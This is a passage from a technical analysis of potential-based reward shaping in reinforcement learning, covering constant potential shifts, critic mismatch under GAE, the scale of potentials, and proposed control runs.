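The first part measures progress. The second is positive when the potential is negative, so the agent earns up to about 0.01 per step for turning on the spot. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected more total reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

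Those totals are undiscounted, whereas GAE gives later rewards less weight. If the critic outputs zero and the agent is 12 cells from the goal, then at λ = 0.95 the shaping terms add 0.78 to the advantage estimate for walking straight to the goal (ignoring turns) and 0.17 to the estimate for standing still. The per-step shaping reward therefore does not make standing still look better than walking to the goal at the start of training.

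The follow-up experiment is consistent with this calculation. Adding 1 to every non-terminal potential turns the bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned, and the share of episodes with loops was 0.47, compared with 0.41 before the shift. The shift also weakens the reward for reaching the goal. In the same calculation, walking's lead over standing still falls from 0.61 to 0.18. After 500,000 steps, training success was still below 5% in five of the shifted runs, compared with three of the original runs.

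The critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from a small view, or reward normalization may scale the shaping terms badly, but neither explanation has been tested. Normalization alone seems an unlikely cause, because all 10 runs with the larger view learned under the same type of reward normalization. The smaller view may have hurt the policy rather than the critic.

### Constant shifts and initial values

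Constant shifts matter much more for Q-learners, according to Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Shifting the potential by b/(γ − 1) adds b to every reward except on the final step. If each step normally pays r and the table starts at Q₀, they recommend

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

With this choice, the first update raises an action's value if the action increased the potential enough to make the shaping term positive, and lowers it if the term was negative. The wrong constant can make a Q-learner repeat the first action it tried or abandon a good one.

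Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid where only the goal gave a reward, with γ = 0.95 and initial values of −1, 0 and 1. For each initial value, only the recommended b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The recommended values were −0.05, 0 and 0.05, so whether the learner found the optimal policy in that time depended on a very small change in the rewards.

When every step gave a reward of −1 instead, the recommended b was close to 1, which shifts the potential by about −20. The potential was set to zero whenever an episode ended, including at the 250-step limit, so the agent received a bonus of roughly 20 for running out of time. In some runs, the agent then kept returning to the state where an earlier episode had timed out. Setting the potential to zero at a training time limit is a mistake, and the large shift made its effect much worse.

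The rule partly carried over to Q-learners with neural networks, in tests with 10 runs per setting. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. There, b = 1 gave the best policies, and only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and each step gives a reward of 1, shifts of zero or below helped and positive shifts failed. The direction of the shift matched the rule, but its exact value mattered little.

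PPO should be less sensitive to added constants, which matter mainly for actions that affect when the episode ends. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this directly by shifting the potential, but their experiment was too small to settle the question. The shift changed the area under the success curve by −0.04, with an interval from −0.38 to +0.31.

### The exact optimal value as the potential

A potential equal to the optimal value function removes any doubt about the quality of the guidance. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* tested this in its market game, in which a broker chooses how fast to trade at each of 5,000 steps. The optimal speed is known at every step. With the exact potential, the expected shaped reward is

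−c · (chosen speed − optimal speed)²

where c is positive and depends on the time step. The agent no longer has to wait for the consequences of a trade, because each reward measures, on average, how bad the current action was. Even with a critic at zero, GAE should then rank actions correctly at any λ.

The experiment used γ = 1, λ = 0.99 and normalized advantages. Over five pairs of runs, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. The average error in trading speed fell by 1.76, but the interval for that change also included zero. In the paper's main comparison, unshaped PPO averaged −7.06 and the optimal policy 0.13, so a gain of 1.57 would close only about a fifth of the gap.

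Noise is one possible reason for the weak result. The shaped reward includes the change in optimal value caused by random market movements, which would help explain the 75% rise in its standard deviation. The network's capacity is a less likely reason, although the evidence comes from a simpler version of the game, without random client orders. In that version, the same type of network had an error of 2.31 when trained on examples of the optimal actions and 5.49 when trained with PPO.

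The experiment evaluated the best checkpoint from each run, so it compared the quality of the resulting policies, not learning speed. It could therefore have missed the early effect of an unadjusted critic.

In a separate test in the same paper, the unshaped critic predicted returns well overall, with an explained variance of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). But its values identified the better of two trading speeds in only 51.7% of 120 states, which is about chance. Explained variance can be high because values differ greatly between states, even when the critic's errors are larger than the differences between actions. This suggests that a shaped critic could absorb nearly all of a potential and still have a mismatch large enough to change which action looks better.

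### The scale of the potential

The paper on the broker also multiplied the original rewards by 100, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The payoff, measured in the original units, fell in every seed, by 29.24 on average, and the critic's explained variance dropped from 0.93 to 0.42. Advantage normalization would cancel the factor of 100 if the critic's values grew in proportion, but the critic first has to learn much larger numbers. Its large errors can also push the gradient's norm above the limit of 0.5, and scaling the gradient back down then shrinks the policy's steps. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary the limit. A very large potential would create a similar difficulty for the critic.

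An earlier robotics study found much less sensitivity. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* trained a simulated humanoid to run with PPO. It compared the task reward alone with two ways of adding rewards for an upright body, a suitable height and symmetrical joints. One rewarded these qualities directly at every step, and the other used them as potentials. Each version had 10 runs.

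The potentials made learning only slightly faster but the results more consistent. The variance between runs ended at 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct bonuses and 2.025 for the task reward alone. When the weight on each bonus varied from a tenth to ten times its usual value, performance changed much less with potentials than with direct bonuses. Direct bonuses kept the robot closer to the designer's target height of 0.60 metres, with an average of 0.596 metres compared with 0.639 for the potential.

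The shaping term used a discount of 1 and PPO used 0.99, so the shaping was not exactly potential-based. The discounts differed because training was less stable when both were 0.99. The mismatch adds a bonus of 0.01 · Φ(s') at every step, which is one hundredth of a direct bonus with the same weight. The instability may arise because, with matching discounts and a positive potential, holding a good posture counts against the agent by (1 − γ)Φ at every step until the critic has learned to predict this penalty.

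The rollouts were only 24 steps long, so at λ = 0.95 the critic's mismatch in the last state has an average weight of 0.53 in the advantage estimates, four times as much as with 128 steps. Two features of the task probably kept this from doing harm. The critic's input included the robot's height, orientation and joint angles, so it could learn the potential. The potential was also small compared with the values it was added to, so it could change by a factor of 100 without much effect on learning. With the weights listed in the paper, the reward for matching the commanded speed was up to 10 per step, a discounted total of about 1,000 at γ = 0.99, while even the enlarged potentials stayed below about 40.

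Adamczyk and colleagues used a different potential, the learner's own value estimate multiplied by a scale η, and varied η. They trained a Q-learner with a neural network on 40 Atari games, using five seeds per setting and 10 million steps per run. With the best non-zero η for each game, scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where they more than doubled. Scores fell in six games. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human level, and η near 2 worked best overall.

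Choosing the best η separately for each game makes the per-game gains look larger than they are. Even if none of the six non-zero settings had any real effect, the best would still come out about 1.3 standard errors above their true average. The aggregate improvement suggests that part of the gain is real, but it may not come from better guidance. For TD(0), this type of shaping is equivalent to raising the learning rate and shrinking the rewards, so η = 2 would triple the learning rate. A comparison with an unshaped learner at a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain this explains.

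The Atari code clipped the game's rewards before adding the shaping term, which preserves the cancellation. Potentials from the latest network also worked much better than potentials from the delayed copy that Q-learners usually keep for stability. Adamczyk and colleagues also saw an improvement in a smaller test on balancing a pendulum with TD3, an actor-critic method. TD3 also learns action values and does not use GAE, so neither experiment tests how λ or rollout length interacts with a moving potential.

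### The missing control

None of these experiments adjusts the critic for the potential, so they don't measure how much of the effect comes from that mismatch. They also lack a control run with the same shaped rewards and the offset critic f − Φ, which should reproduce the unshaped run. If it does, ordinary shaped runs differ from unshaped ones because the critic doesn't account for the potential.

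Three further runs would help to separate the explanations for the failures on SimpleCrossing:

| Rewards and critic | Change to the pipeline | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped, f − Φ | Divisor from the original rewards only, also applied to Φ | Any difference from the unshaped run points to an error in the code or a drifting divisor |
| Shaped, ordinary | Same divisor as above | Fewer failures would implicate reward normalization |
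| Shaped, ordinary | Φ added to the critic's input | Fewer failures would implicate the critic's limited view |

In the first control, the death rate under the straight-line potential should also fall with the 7 × 7 view, from 0.533 to about 0.225, the rate without shaping.

Small rounding differences can grow over a long run, so two matching learners may eventually produce different policies. The strictest check is therefore to compare advantage estimates on the first rollout, where they should agree on every sample up to rounding. Later results need enough seeds for a statistical comparison. If the true failure rate is 30% with shaping and zero in the control, 20 seeds per condition would typically give six failures against zero, with a p-value of about 0.02.

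None of these studies ran the offset-critic control, and it appears that no published experiment has run it with a neural network. Li et al. and Khabibullaev and Dandekar state the identity behind it but do not train a learner that uses it. Wiewiora proved the equivalent result for tabular learners. The closest experiment is Müller and Kudenko's comparison of shifts and initial values, but it covers only constant offsets in Q-learners.
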